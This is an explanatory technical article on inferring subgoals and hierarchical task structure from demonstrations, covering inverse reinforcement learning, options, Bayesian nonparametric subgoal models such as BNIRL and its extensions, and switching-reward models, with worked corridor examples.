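# Inferring subgoals and hierarchical task structure from demonstrations

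## What it means to explain behavior by subgoals

Subgoal inference uses a recording of someone doing a task to work out which intermediate aims organized their behavior. The recording, called a *demonstration*, is a sequence of states of the world, usually with the action that followed each one. The *demonstrator* (many papers say "expert") is the person, animal or program that produced it. A *subgoal* is a state, or a set of states, that a model treats the demonstrator as trying to reach during part of the task, such as the needle being clear of the tissue or the last plate being off the table. A *decomposition* is the whole inferred structure, with the pieces of the task, their goals and their order or nesting.

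Roboticists want to break demonstrations into parts because the parts can be reused. A robot that has learned to grasp a plate from one long recording may be able to grasp plates in another kitchen. Psychologists study a related ability in people, who readily see a stranger's movements as steps toward a goal. Much of the technical work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from numerical rewards.

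### Acting for reward

The basic model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which describes acting step by step. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward is *Markovian* if it also depends only on the current state and action.

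A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discounted return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$, and the *value function* is the return one can expect from a state when following a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots \mid s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

The *Q-function* is the same quantity with the first action held fixed. For the best possible policy it satisfies a recursive equation, one of the Bellman equations:

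$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^*$. Where two actions tie, either will do.

For example, a robot in a corridor of five cells in a row can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching cell 5, which ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From cell 3, stepping right is slightly better than stepping left. Stepping right puts the reward two steps away, so $Q^*(3,\text{right}) = 0.9$, while stepping left puts it four steps away, so $Q^*(3,\text{left}) = 0.9^3 = 0.729$.

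### From behavior back to reward

There are two broad ways to learn from a demonstration. *Behavior cloning* fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward that would make those actions good or likely, and derives a policy from it. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare the two for a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert driver. A cloned policy reproduces the expert's right turn at a particular intersection but may fail at an intersection the expert never visited. A reward that favors fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. However, many different rewards fit the same driving, and this ambiguity becomes serious when the question is what someone wanted for its own sake.

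Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so IRL needs a model of imperfect choice. The usual one is the *softmax choice model*, in which actions of higher expected return are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At $\beta=0$, the robot in cell 3 chooses between its two actions with equal probability. At $\beta=10$ it steps right about 85% of the time, and at $\beta=50$ it almost always does. Only the product of $\beta$ and the differences in $Q^*$ matters, so a careless demonstrator facing large differences looks the same as a careful one facing small differences. The formula gives every recorded action a probability under a candidate reward, so one can compare candidates against a demonstration.

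### A walk that no single reward picks out

The robot now walks from cell 1 to cell 5 and back, four steps right and then four steps left. It goes right the first time it is in cell 3 and left the second time, so no rule that assigns one fixed action to each cell can produce this path.

One might still hope for a reward under which both actions are optimal in cell 3. Such rewards exist. The emptiest is a constant, which makes any behavior at all optimal, as Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. But for the walk to be optimal, left and right have to tie in cells 2, 3 and 4, and then a robot that paces between cells 3 and 4 forever is optimal as well. The reward permits the round trip and does nothing to pick it out. (A deadline would help, since the best action can then depend on the time left, but a countdown is already a form of memory.)

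With the softmax model, we can quantify how poorly a single Markovian reward explains the walk. Under any such reward, the robot has the same probability $p$ of stepping right from cell 3 on both visits, so the probability that it steps right on the first and left on the second is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. The same bound holds for cells 2 and 4, so the whole walk has a probability of at most 1/64. If the robot instead aims at cell 5 for four steps and at cell 1 for the next four, with $\beta=10$ and the rewards used above, the probability is about 0.17, more than ten times this bound. A fair comparison must also penalize the two-goal explanation for its extra unknown, the time at which the robot turns.

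The same problem arises outside corridors. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three notions of a task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories) and proved that each includes tasks no Markovian reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must stick to it. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two policies that repeat an action optimal, which is the same kind of tie as in the corridor. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings of small environments. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and more were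 inexpressible when the acceptable policies were less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which a Markovian reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

A single reward can often describe a demonstrator's behavior, but less concisely than subgoals can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) describes a demonstrator who visits several target positions before heading for a final one. A global reward can describe this behavior only with many redundant entries for particular states and actions, while a short list of targets would be enough. A separate reason to look for structure is that one reward cannot single out the behavior of a demonstrator who acts differently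 in the same state.

### Memory, changing rewards, subgoals

One fix is to enlarge the state. The cell number is enough to predict where a step will take the robot, but it doesn't record how much of the task the robot has completed. Adding a flag that is set when the robot reaches cell 5 turns the five states into ten. "Go right until the flag is set, then go left" is then an ordinary policy, and an ordinary reward for reaching cell 1 with the flag set makes it optimal. Reward machines, small automata that keep such records, develop this idea. It is hard to know what to remember, though. Each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to try to learn rewards defined over the entire history, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

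Another repair keeps the state the same and lets the reward change over time. A hidden label indicates which reward is active, first one for reaching cell 5 and then one for reaching cell 1. Papers on such models often call the label an *intention*, but it is an index in the model that may or may not correspond to anything in the demonstrator's mind. The reward for each label can be arbitrarily complex. For example, it might favor speed on the way out and quiet on the way back.

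A sequence of subgoals is a more restricted version of the changing reward. Michini and How give each subgoal $g$ a positive constant reward at $g$ and zero everywhere else. Explaining the walk then takes two subgoals, cell 5 and cell 1, and the search covers five candidate cells instead of every possible reward function. Šošić and colleagues argue that the restriction loses little expressive power, since combinations of such points can reproduce equally complex behavior. That may be true, but some requirements are hard to express as subgoals, such as keeping a cup level while crossing a room, because the demonstrator has to meet them the whole way.

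All three repairs can predict the same steps for this walk. The flag, the label and the position in the list of subgoals carry the same bit of information, and recording more laps would not distinguish them. They differ in what the analyst must supply beforehand: the right thing to remember for the flag, a rule for when rewards change for the label, and the assumption that goals are places for the list.

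### Options

Reinforcement learning already had a formal way to describe one leg of such a walk. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an *option* as a policy $\pi$ with an initiation set $I$, the states in which the option may start, and a termination condition $\zeta(s)$, the probability that it stops on arriving in state $s$. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open. In the corridor, "go to 5" may start in cells 1 to 4, always steps right, and stops in cell 5. "Go to 1" is its mirror image. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

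The robot makes its round trip by running the two options one after the other. Although each option is Markovian on its own, the chain is not, because what the robot does in cell 3 depends on which option is running. The execution of the plan keeps track of the current option, which supplies the memory missing from the state.

Sutton and colleagues also showed how to train an option toward a subgoal. One assigns a value $g(s)$ to each state in which the option may end. If the option starts in $s$ and ends after $k$ steps in $s_k$, its value is

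$$V_g(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^k g(s_k)\right]$$

In a grid of connected rooms, the researchers set this value to 1 at a target hallway and to 0 at the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. A standard learning rule, applied to purely random movement, then found values close to the correct ones for eight hallway options. The researchers chose the hallways themselves and say that they do not address where subgoals come from. Inferring subgoals from recorded behavior is the converse problem.

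### Hidden labels and how to fit them

A *hidden Markov model* describes a sequence in which each visible item depends on an unobserved label. The model consists of the probability of each label at the start, the probability of passing from one label to another at each step, and the probability of each visible item under each label. In the corridor, the labels are "heading for 5" and "heading for 1", and the visible items are the robot's steps. Suppose a label persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and the robot moves in the direction of its current label with probability 0.85. If the robot takes four steps right and then four left, a labeling that changes once in the middle is about 115 times as probable as one that stays at "heading for 5" throughout. Matching the four left steps multiplies the probability by $(0.85/0.15)^4$, or about 1,030, and the change of label divides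 it by 9. If the robot instead takes a single step left in the middle of a long walk right, changing the label and then changing it back divides the probability by 81, while matching that step multiplies it by less than 6. The step is therefore more probably a slip than a change of aim. Standard algorithms compute the most probable labeling in time proportional to the length of the recording.

*Expectation-maximization* estimates the parameters of such a model when nobody has labeled the data. If one knew the labels, one could estimate the probabilities by counting, and if one knew the probabilities, one could compute how likely each label is at each step. The algorithm starts from a guess at the probabilities and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes how likely each label is at every moment, and the maximization step re-estimates the probabilities, counting each moment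 fractionally toward each label. No round lowers the probability of the data, but the process can settle on an answer that is only locally best, so practitioners try several starting guesses. Two labels that start with identical parameters stay identical. In the basic version, the user also fixes the number of labels in advance. When each label stands for a reward, the maximization step includes solving an IRL problem, so every round requires a lot of computation. Šošić and colleagues describe a line of IRL work that began by grouping whole demonstrations in this way and later added hidden Markov structure so that the reward could change over time.

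### What a method can return

Different methods return different kinds of results for the same recording, and it is easy to read more into a result than it contains. The least informative result is a *segmentation*, which divides the recording in time. For the round trip, the segmentation is a single boundary after step four. Researchers can compare this boundary with those that human observers mark, but it does not explain the turn or predict what a robot starting in cell 2 would do.

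Policies give that prediction, and a robot can run them as they stand, but they fail when the world changes in a way the demonstration never covered. If an obstacle blocks cell 4 and a side passage leads around it, a policy that steps right in cell 3 pushes against the obstacle. A subgoal still works after the change, because "reach cell 5" and a map of the new corridor are enough to plan a new route. But if there are two side passages, the subgoal gives no reason to prefer the quieter one. That preference requires a reward that covers noise as well as arrival. Rewards can also rank outcomes that nobody demonstrated, such as arriving late and not arriving at all, but the data constrain rewards less than they constrain policies or subgoals.

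Šošić and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that model the task behind the behavior, among which they include IRL and options, and methods that work directly on trajectories. A trajectory method can divide a recording neatly and reproduce every movement without representing what the movements were for.

A program adds order, repetition and conditions, as in "go to the end, come back, and repeat until someone calls." It can be used to predict behavior in a different corridor if its terms still apply there. A recording made in a five-cell corridor fits both "go to cell 5" and "go to the far end", but in a ten-cell corridor those instructions lead to different places.

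## Bayesian inference of an unknown number of subgoals

Basic expectation-maximization requires the user to choose the number of labels beforehand, but with a real recording, the user often wants to find out that number too. Michini and How's algorithm, usually called BNIRL (Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning), infers both the number of subgoals and their locations. "Nonparametric" here means that the model sets no limit on the number of subgoals, so it can use more of them for a more complicated demonstration.

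Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible explanation a probability before the data are seen. Each prior probability is then multiplied by the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that explanation were true, and the products are rescaled to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. In BNIRL, an explanation divides the recorded actions into groups and assigns one subgoal to each group.

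### The parts of the model

The recording consists of $N$ state-action pairs $(s_i,a_i)$. As in the corridor, each subgoal $g$ is a single state, with a constant reward $c$ at $g$ and none elsewhere. (Michini and How also allow a subgoal to be the set of all states that share certain features.) The softmax model gives the probability $P(a_i\mid s_i,g)$ that a demonstrator in state $s_i$ and heading for $g$ chooses action $a_i$. Its Q-values, $Q^*(s,a\mid g)$, now depend on the subgoal.

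The prior over groupings is the *Chinese restaurant process* (CRP), which takes its name from a story about customers choosing tables in a restaurant that never runs out of them. The first customer sits at the first table. Each later customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant $\eta$, the *concentration*. In BNIRL the customers are the state-action pairs and the tables are the groups. If $z_i$ is the group of observation $i$, and $n_j$ of the earlier observations belong to group $j$, then

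$$P(z_i=j\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})=\begin{cases}\dfrac{n_j}{i-1+\eta} & \text{for an existing group}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta}{i-1+\eta} & \text{for a new group}\end{cases}$$

An observation is more likely to join a larger group, which keeps the number of subgoals down. The user no longer sets that number but still influences it through $\eta$. Under the prior, 100 observations form about five groups on average when $\eta=1$ and about sixteen when $\eta=5$. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) uses the same process to model how people infer subgoals, but groups whole walks by their whole sequence of subgoals.

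Multiplying the parts together gives the joint probability of the observations $O$, the groupings $z$ and the subgoals $g$:

$$P(O,z,g)=\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i\mid s_i,g_{z_i})}_{\text{likelihood}}\;\underbrace{P(z)}_{\text{CRP}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(g_j)}_{\text{prior on subgoals}}$$

Here $J$ is the number of groups. A good explanation uses few subgoals to make the recorded actions likely, because each extra subgoal lowers the explanation's prior probability by adding another factor $P(g_j)$ and making the grouping less probable.

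### The two sampling steps

Ten observations can already be grouped in 115,975 ways, so nobody can compute the full posterior for a recording of realistic length. Michini and How use *Gibbs sampling*, which draws explanations at random in proportion to their posterior probability. It redraws one unknown at a time, holding the others fixed. BNIRL starts with every observation in one group, then alternates between redrawing the subgoals and redrawing the group assignments.

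To reassign an observation, the algorithm removes it from its group and treats it as the last customer to arrive. Suppose the other nine observations form a group of 6 and a group of 3, with $\eta=1$. The prior probabilities are then 0.6 for the large group, 0.3 for the small one and 0.1 for a new one. Suppose also that the recorded action has a likelihood of 0.1 under the large group's subgoal, 0.6 under the small group's and 0.2 under the subgoal drawn for a new group. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.02, which normalize to posterior probabilities of about 0.23, 0.69 and 0.08. The small group is the most probable because its subgoal makes the recorded action six times as likely, which outweighs the large group's two-to-one advantage in size. The algorithm then draws a group with these probabilities. The number of subgoals rises when it draws a new group and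 falls when a group loses its last member and is deleted.

To redraw the subgoal of group $j$, the algorithm weighs each candidate $g$ by how well it explains all the actions in the group:

$$P(g_j=g\mid z,O)\propto P(g)\prod_{i:\,z_i=j}P(a_i\mid s_i,g)$$

The joint probability implies a product here, but Michini and How's equation 17 has a sum over the observations. Suppose one candidate gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.02. The sum slightly favors the second candidate, 1.01 to 1.00, even though it makes one of the actions very unlikely. The product favors the first, 0.25 to about 0.02. The sum may be a misprint, but anyone implementing the algorithm from the paper should use the product, as Šošić and colleagues do.

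Michini and How prove that, if the model generated the data, the explanation drawn most often converges to the most probable one as the number of rounds goes to infinity. They do not determine how fast it converges.

### Candidates from the recording

Every likelihood in these two steps requires $Q^*$ for some subgoal, and computing $Q^*$ means solving a planning problem over the whole state space. Most IRL methods adjust the reward in each iteration and must then solve the problem again. BNIRL chooses from a fixed list of rewards, one per candidate subgoal, so it can solve every planning problem once at the start and reuse the solutions.

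Michini and How restrict the list to states that appear in the demonstrations, although it could contain every state. Five demonstrations of 15 actions each contain at most 75 different states, even if the world has millions. The number of planning problems therefore depends on the amount of data, not on the number of sampling rounds, though each problem is still harder in a larger world.

Restricting subgoals to states in the recording assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal. This assumption fails if the recording stops early or the demonstrator gives up. Šošić and colleagues consider an agent that heads for a distant goal, is distracted for a while and then resumes its original course. A single subgoal outside the recording can explain both stretches of the original course, but under the restriction the method has to add a separate subgoal near the place where the agent broke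 off.

### Three grid experiments

Michini and How tested BNIRL on a 20-by-20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In the first experiment, a simulated demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. BNIRL's error reached its minimum after about 40 iterations, and the most frequently sampled subgoals were the correct ones. After 100 iterations, the assignments of some actions to subgoals had still not settled, because those actions fitted more than one subgoal.

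The second experiment compared BNIRL with three methods that look for a single reward: Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method, maximum margin planning and Bayesian IRL. The setup favored these methods because the demonstrations were generated from a single reward, a weighted sum of the distances to six landmarks. BNIRL, feature matching and maximum margin planning reached the same error within 20 iterations, and Bayesian IRL took about 100.

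| Method | Setup (seconds) | Each iteration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 |
| Feature matching | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 |

BNIRL's computation time goes into solving the planning problems at the start. Over 20 iterations it takes about 20 seconds in total, compared with 24 for maximum margin planning and 33 for feature matching. Michini and How caution that they had not optimized any of the code, and they conclude only that the overall computation is similar.

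In the third experiment, the demonstrator started at a cell on the edge of the grid, visited three other cells and returned to the start. None of the single-reward methods converged on this loop. They failed for much the same reason as in the corridor, where a reward that permitted the round trip also permitted endless pacing. BNIRL recovered all four subgoals and performed almost exactly as before.

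The loop result is good evidence that a changing subgoal can explain behavior that one simple reward cannot. The experiments are weaker evidence that BNIRL can predict behavior, because Michini and How measured error as how often the learned policy disagreed with the demonstrator on the same state-action pairs the algorithm had learned from. A method can do well on this measure without predicting behavior elsewhere. The demonstrators were also programs that acted optimally, and in two of the three experiments they pursued the kind of subgoal that BNIRL is designed to infer.

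### Time and place

In the CRP, the probability of a seating plan does not depend on the order in which the customers arrive, so the observations are *exchangeable*. This simplifies sampling, because the sampler can treat any observation as the last to arrive, but it also means that BNIRL treats a demonstration as an unordered collection of state-action pairs.

Suppose the corridor robot makes two full laps, while another robot wavers on its way out, passing through cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, and then walks straight back to cell 1. Both walks contain the same sixteen state-action pairs, so BNIRL returns the same posterior for both. An observer who saw the order of the steps would probably describe the first robot as having two destinations and the second as unsteady.

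An observation's location also has no effect on its prior probability of joining a group. Šošić and colleagues show that this makes BNIRL nearly useless for predicting behavior in new states. Suppose BNIRL has correctly assigned four steps of one lap to cell 5 and the other four to cell 1, with $\eta=1$. For the next observation, each of these subgoals has prior probability 4/9 and a new one has 1/9, wherever the robot is. Michini and How proposed a rule for choosing a subgoal in a new state, but Šošić and colleagues found that the state cancels out of it.

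One can repair this after the inference by visiting the subgoals in the order the demonstrator reached them. Michini and colleagues built on this idea with a procedure that turns each subgoal into an option. The procedure needs a measure of distance between states, and it does not work for several recordings that follow different orders. Because it runs after the inference, it also cannot improve the inference itself, which classifies an odd step as a slip or a change of aim without any information about time.

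### Corners, borders and nearby goals

Šošić and colleagues also object to the softmax likelihood because $\beta$ only matters in combination with the size of the rewards. As a result, the arbitrary constant $c$ affects how competent the demonstrator looks, and $\beta$ has no natural scale.

The likelihood also depends on how far away the subgoal is. In a long corridor with $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=10$ and a reward of 1 on arrival, a step toward a goal in the next cell has probability 0.87. A step toward a goal twenty cells away has probability 0.56, little better than chance, because discounting shrinks the difference in value between stepping toward the goal and stepping away. The same step is therefore much stronger evidence for a near goal than for a far one. Someone who believes that recordings tend to end at a goal might want this preference, but it belongs in the prior on subgoals, where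 it is easy to see and change.

Corners and borders cause a similar distortion when movement is unreliable. An agent that tries to stay at a subgoal in the middle of a room keeps slipping off it, but in a corner many of the slips run into a wall and leave the agent in place. The agent therefore collects the reward more often in the corner, which makes the Q-values larger and increases the differences between good and bad actions. Šošić and colleagues computed the posterior for a demonstrator who walked straight up through a grid. BNIRL's likelihood put too much probability on the upper border, the corners, and the cells near the end of the path, whereas one would expect the posterior to favor cells above the path and fall off to either side.

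Their remedy is to rescale the Q-values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1:

$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a\mid g)=\frac{Q^*(s,a\mid g)-\min_{a'}Q^*(s,a'\mid g)}{\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a'\mid g)-\min_{a'}Q^*(s,a'\mid g)}$$

$$P(a\mid s,g)\propto e^{\beta Q^{\bullet}(s,a\mid g)}$$

Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it now changes nothing. The parameter $\beta$ has a fixed meaning, since the best action is always $e^\beta$ times as likely as the worst. In the long corridor, a step toward the goal is equally likely whether the goal is twenty cells away or in the next cell. On the upward walk, the new posterior spread out along the continuation of the path, and the excess at the corners shrank. However, the rescaling stretches every choice to the same range, so a decision that barely matters counts as much as one that determines whether the demonstrator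 arrives at all.

### Groups that follow distance

The other change that Šošić and colleagues made was to replace the CRP with a *distance-dependent* version. Customers now choose other customers to sit with instead of choosing tables. Each item $i$ draws one link, to itself or to another item $j$:

$$P(c_i=j)\propto\begin{cases}\nu & \text{if } j=i\\ f(\Delta_{ij}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

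where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance between the two and $f$ decreases with distance. All items connected by some chain of links form one group and share a subgoal. The constant $\nu$ makes items more likely to link to themselves, which favors more groups.

The model, ddBNIRL, comes in two versions. The spatial version links states to states and measures the distance from one to another as the expected number of steps by the best route, so two cells on either side of a long wall are far apart. Each state has a single subgoal, so this version suits a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same place. The temporal version links observations to observations by the time between them, which favors long stretches under one subgoal. Only the temporal version can describe the round trip in the corridor, where the robot leaves cell 3 in different directions. Adding a constant to $f$ lets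 distant items link, so that a demonstrator can return to an earlier subgoal. Hidden Markov reward models also make subgoals persist over time, but they have to estimate the probability of switching from each label to every other label.

Gibbs sampling now redraws links. A new link can merge two groups at once, and removing one can split a group, so the sampler moves between explanations faster than when it reassigns observations one by one. To decide on a merger of groups $A$ and $B$, it compares the probability of all their actions under one shared subgoal with the probability under two separate subgoals:

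$$\frac{L(A\cup B)}{L(A)\,L(B)},\qquad L(C)=\sum_g P(g)\prod_{i\in C}P(a_i\mid s_i,g)$$

Suppose only the two ends of a corridor are possible subgoals, each with prior probability 1/2, and a step toward the current subgoal has probability 0.85. For two groups of four right steps each, the marginal likelihood of the steps is about twice as high if the groups share one subgoal as if each has its own, which favors merging them. One subgoal explains the steps as well as two, and its prior probability of 1/2 is counted once instead of twice. For a group of four right steps and a group of four left steps, the same ratio is about 1/260, which favors keeping them separate.

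The sampler does not need to choose particular subgoals, because $L$ averages over all the candidates. The user can compute the posterior over each group's subgoal afterwards. On Michini and How's first task, one of these posteriors spread widely over the far side of a wall. Any goal in that region would have led the demonstrator around the same end of the wall, so reporting a single point would have overstated the certainty about the subgoal.

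Šošić and colleagues ran their comparison on random environments with 100 states and 10 actions, where a simulated expert chose the best action 90% of the time. When only a few states had rewards, BNIRL and the spatial model both needed fewer demonstrations than methods that infer a single reward function or fit a policy directly. As more states had rewards, BNIRL's performance dropped sharply, while the spatial model still outperformed the alternatives. They also tested an extended BNIRL that assigned each new state to the subgoal of the nearest observation after inference. It also performed worse than the spatial model, so using location during inference improved performance.

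They then guided a robot arm by hand through eight movement tasks and recorded its position in a plane. On average, the temporal model's subgoals were over 70% closer than BNIRL's to the correct ones, and in most tasks its typical error was about one grid cell, or 1 cm. Both methods could choose only visited states, so the comparison is fair to BNIRL in that respect. But the researchers marked the correct subgoals themselves, placing each at the end of a segment. They also summarized each recording by its median error, which largely hides the much larger errors that both methods made around the moments when the subgoal changed.

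### Goals with constraints

To handle requirements such as keeping a cup level, which subgoals alone express badly, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended BNIRL so that each group has a subgoal and, where needed, a set of constraints that apply only during that part of the task. A constraint requires some feature $f$, such as the angle between a tool and a pipe, to stay within a tolerance $\zeta$ of its average value $\hat f$ in the group:

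$$|f-\hat f|\le\zeta$$

States that violate an active constraint become unreachable in the planning problem. The Gibbs sampler redraws a group's subgoal and constraints together. The paper prints the same sum as Michini and How at this step, but under the model it should again be a product. To limit computation, a group has either all the candidate constraints or none, and the algorithm precomputes the Q-values for a range of possible averages.

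Their main test was to pass a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from a single demonstration on a straight pipe and then planned movements from 100 random starting positions on four pipes. BNIRL's subgoals led to success every time on the straight pipe and never on the three bent ones. Adding subgoals did not help, since points along a straight line don't show how to follow a curve. With constraints, the planner succeeded at least 95 times out of 100 on every pipe. The researchers' handwritten reward succeeded 16 times on a pipe with a 180-degree bend and never on one with several bends.

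The improvement is large, but the setup made inference considerably easier. The features included the clamp's distance from the center of the pipe and its angle to the pipe, which together nearly specify how to do the task. The researchers also tuned the tolerance by experiment. The method still had to infer from one recording when the rule applied, and it correctly activated the constraints only once the clamp had reached the pipe.

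Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, criticize this design because the number of planning problems would grow exponentially with the number of features if each feature could have its own limits. Park and colleagues therefore limited either all features or none. The constraints also cannot cover contact forces, since they work by blocking positions and orientations. Willibald and Lee model the typical feature values of each group as a normal distribution, separately from the planning, so the number of planning problems no longer depends on the number of features, and the features can include force.

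Willibald and Lee also changed how they measure goal-directedness. BNIRL judges each action alone, assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally from the next step on. They instead divide the return the demonstrator actually earned on the way to the candidate subgoal by the best possible return. With a single reward on arrival and reliable movement, this ratio is $\gamma$ to the power of the number of wasted steps, so a direct path scores 1, and with $\gamma=0.9$ a path with five wasted steps scores 0.59. One promising step followed by a long detour therefore no longer counts as strong evidence for a subgoal. They report better segmentation than earlier methods in tasks that involve contact forces, tested on two robots. Three demonstrations were enough to learn one of these tasks.

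### Larger problems

Heavy computation has limited this family of methods from the start. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that BNIRL's likelihood takes a lot of computation with large state spaces and long recordings. One way to avoid the planning problems is to use a controller that can already steer toward a given point. The closer the recorded action is to the controller's, the higher its likelihood. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (Maske, Kieson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Michini and colleagues applied this idea to a quadrotor drone, though only for a simple flight through four points.

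Maske and colleagues replaced Gibbs sampling with a clustering method that starts a new group whenever a point lies too far from the center of every existing one. This method is fast but returns a single answer with no measure of uncertainty. They derived instructions from the resulting subgoals and tested them on 113 people learning to load a truck with a model excavator. The instructions improved the learners' speed, safety and retention. Such subgoals can evidently be useful for teaching, whether or not the experts had them in mind.

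Recent work on speed has mostly concerned related problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends Bayesian IRL to higher-dimensional tasks, but it infers reward functions, not subgoals. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses the CRP to group whole demonstrations by the reward behind them. Dividing the sampling among eight processors made it 4.79 times as fast, but the agreement between the inferred and true groups fell from 0.80 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The processors' estimates diverged slightly, so the program counted one group as several. Katupilla and Lakshminath consider this a fixable fault in how the program combines results.

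Their other results are more relevant to subgoal inference. In a test with two kinds of demonstrator, runs of 300 rounds ended with three or four groups, while the main run of 500 rounds found the correct two. A user who stopped early would have had no obvious sign of the error. With three kinds of demonstrator, the sampler found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the wrong ones, with an agreement of 0.58. One kind was supposed to seek blue objects and avoid red ones, but the grid happened to contain no blue objects, so its only effective preference was to avoid red. Much of its behavior therefore looked like that of the demonstrators who sought black objects.

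## Rewards that switch during an episode

BNIRL gives each group of actions a single place to reach. A more general model gives each part of a recording a full reward function, which can also cover preferences along the way. The model has $K$ rewards, $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and a hidden label $z_t$ that selects one at each step $t$. The demonstrator follows the softmax policy $\pi_{z_t}$ for the selected reward. In this section, *intention* means the label $z_t$.

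If the labels form a Markov chain, the probability of a sequence of labels and actions, given the states, is

$$P(z,a\mid s)=P(z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n}P(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The last product measures how well the selected rewards explain the actions. The methods differ most in the remaining terms, which describe how the label changes.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

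Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2011) used expectation-maximization to group trajectories and fit a reward to each group. Their method can separate hurried drivers from cautious ones, but because it assumes one reward per trajectory, it cannot explain the round trip in the corridor, where the aim changes halfway through.

Surana and Srivastava (2014) let the label change within a trajectory. Like BNIRL, their Bayesian model does not fix the number of labels in advance, but it gives extra probability to keeping the current label. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) write in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that without such a preference, these models often create redundant labels and switch rapidly among them. They add that the Bayesian computation can be intractable even in moderately sized worlds. Nguyen and colleagues (2015) avoided this computation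 by returning to expectation-maximization, though only for environments where planning reduces to linear equations. Ranchod and colleagues (2015) let several trajectories share rewards, so that a reward inferred from one trajectory can explain part of another.

### Four accounts of the switch

The dynamic IRL of Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, has no sudden switches. The reward is a weighted sum of a few maps $u_k$, each giving a value to every place, and the weights drift over time:

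$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k}w_k(t)\,u_k(s)$$

For example, as a mouse drinks, the weight on a map that assigns value to water can fall while the weight on a map that assigns value to home rises. The weights follow a random walk, so large jumps are unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues instead use a Markov chain in hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), so the chance of a switch depends only on the current label. If a mouse stops seeking water with probability 0.02 per step, that probability is the same whether the mouse has just drunk or has not yet found the water.

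Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Their method, SWIRL, is unrelated to Krishnan and colleagues' robotics method of the same name. The next label depends on both the current label and the current state, $P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,s_t)$, so a mouse at the water port can be more likely to change its aim than a mouse elsewhere. The reward may also depend on the last $L$ states, so the model can represent a mouse that prefers places it has not just visited. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly with $L$. A maze with 127 places has 16,129 ordered pairs of places, although at most 508 can occur in succession if each place has only four possible successors.

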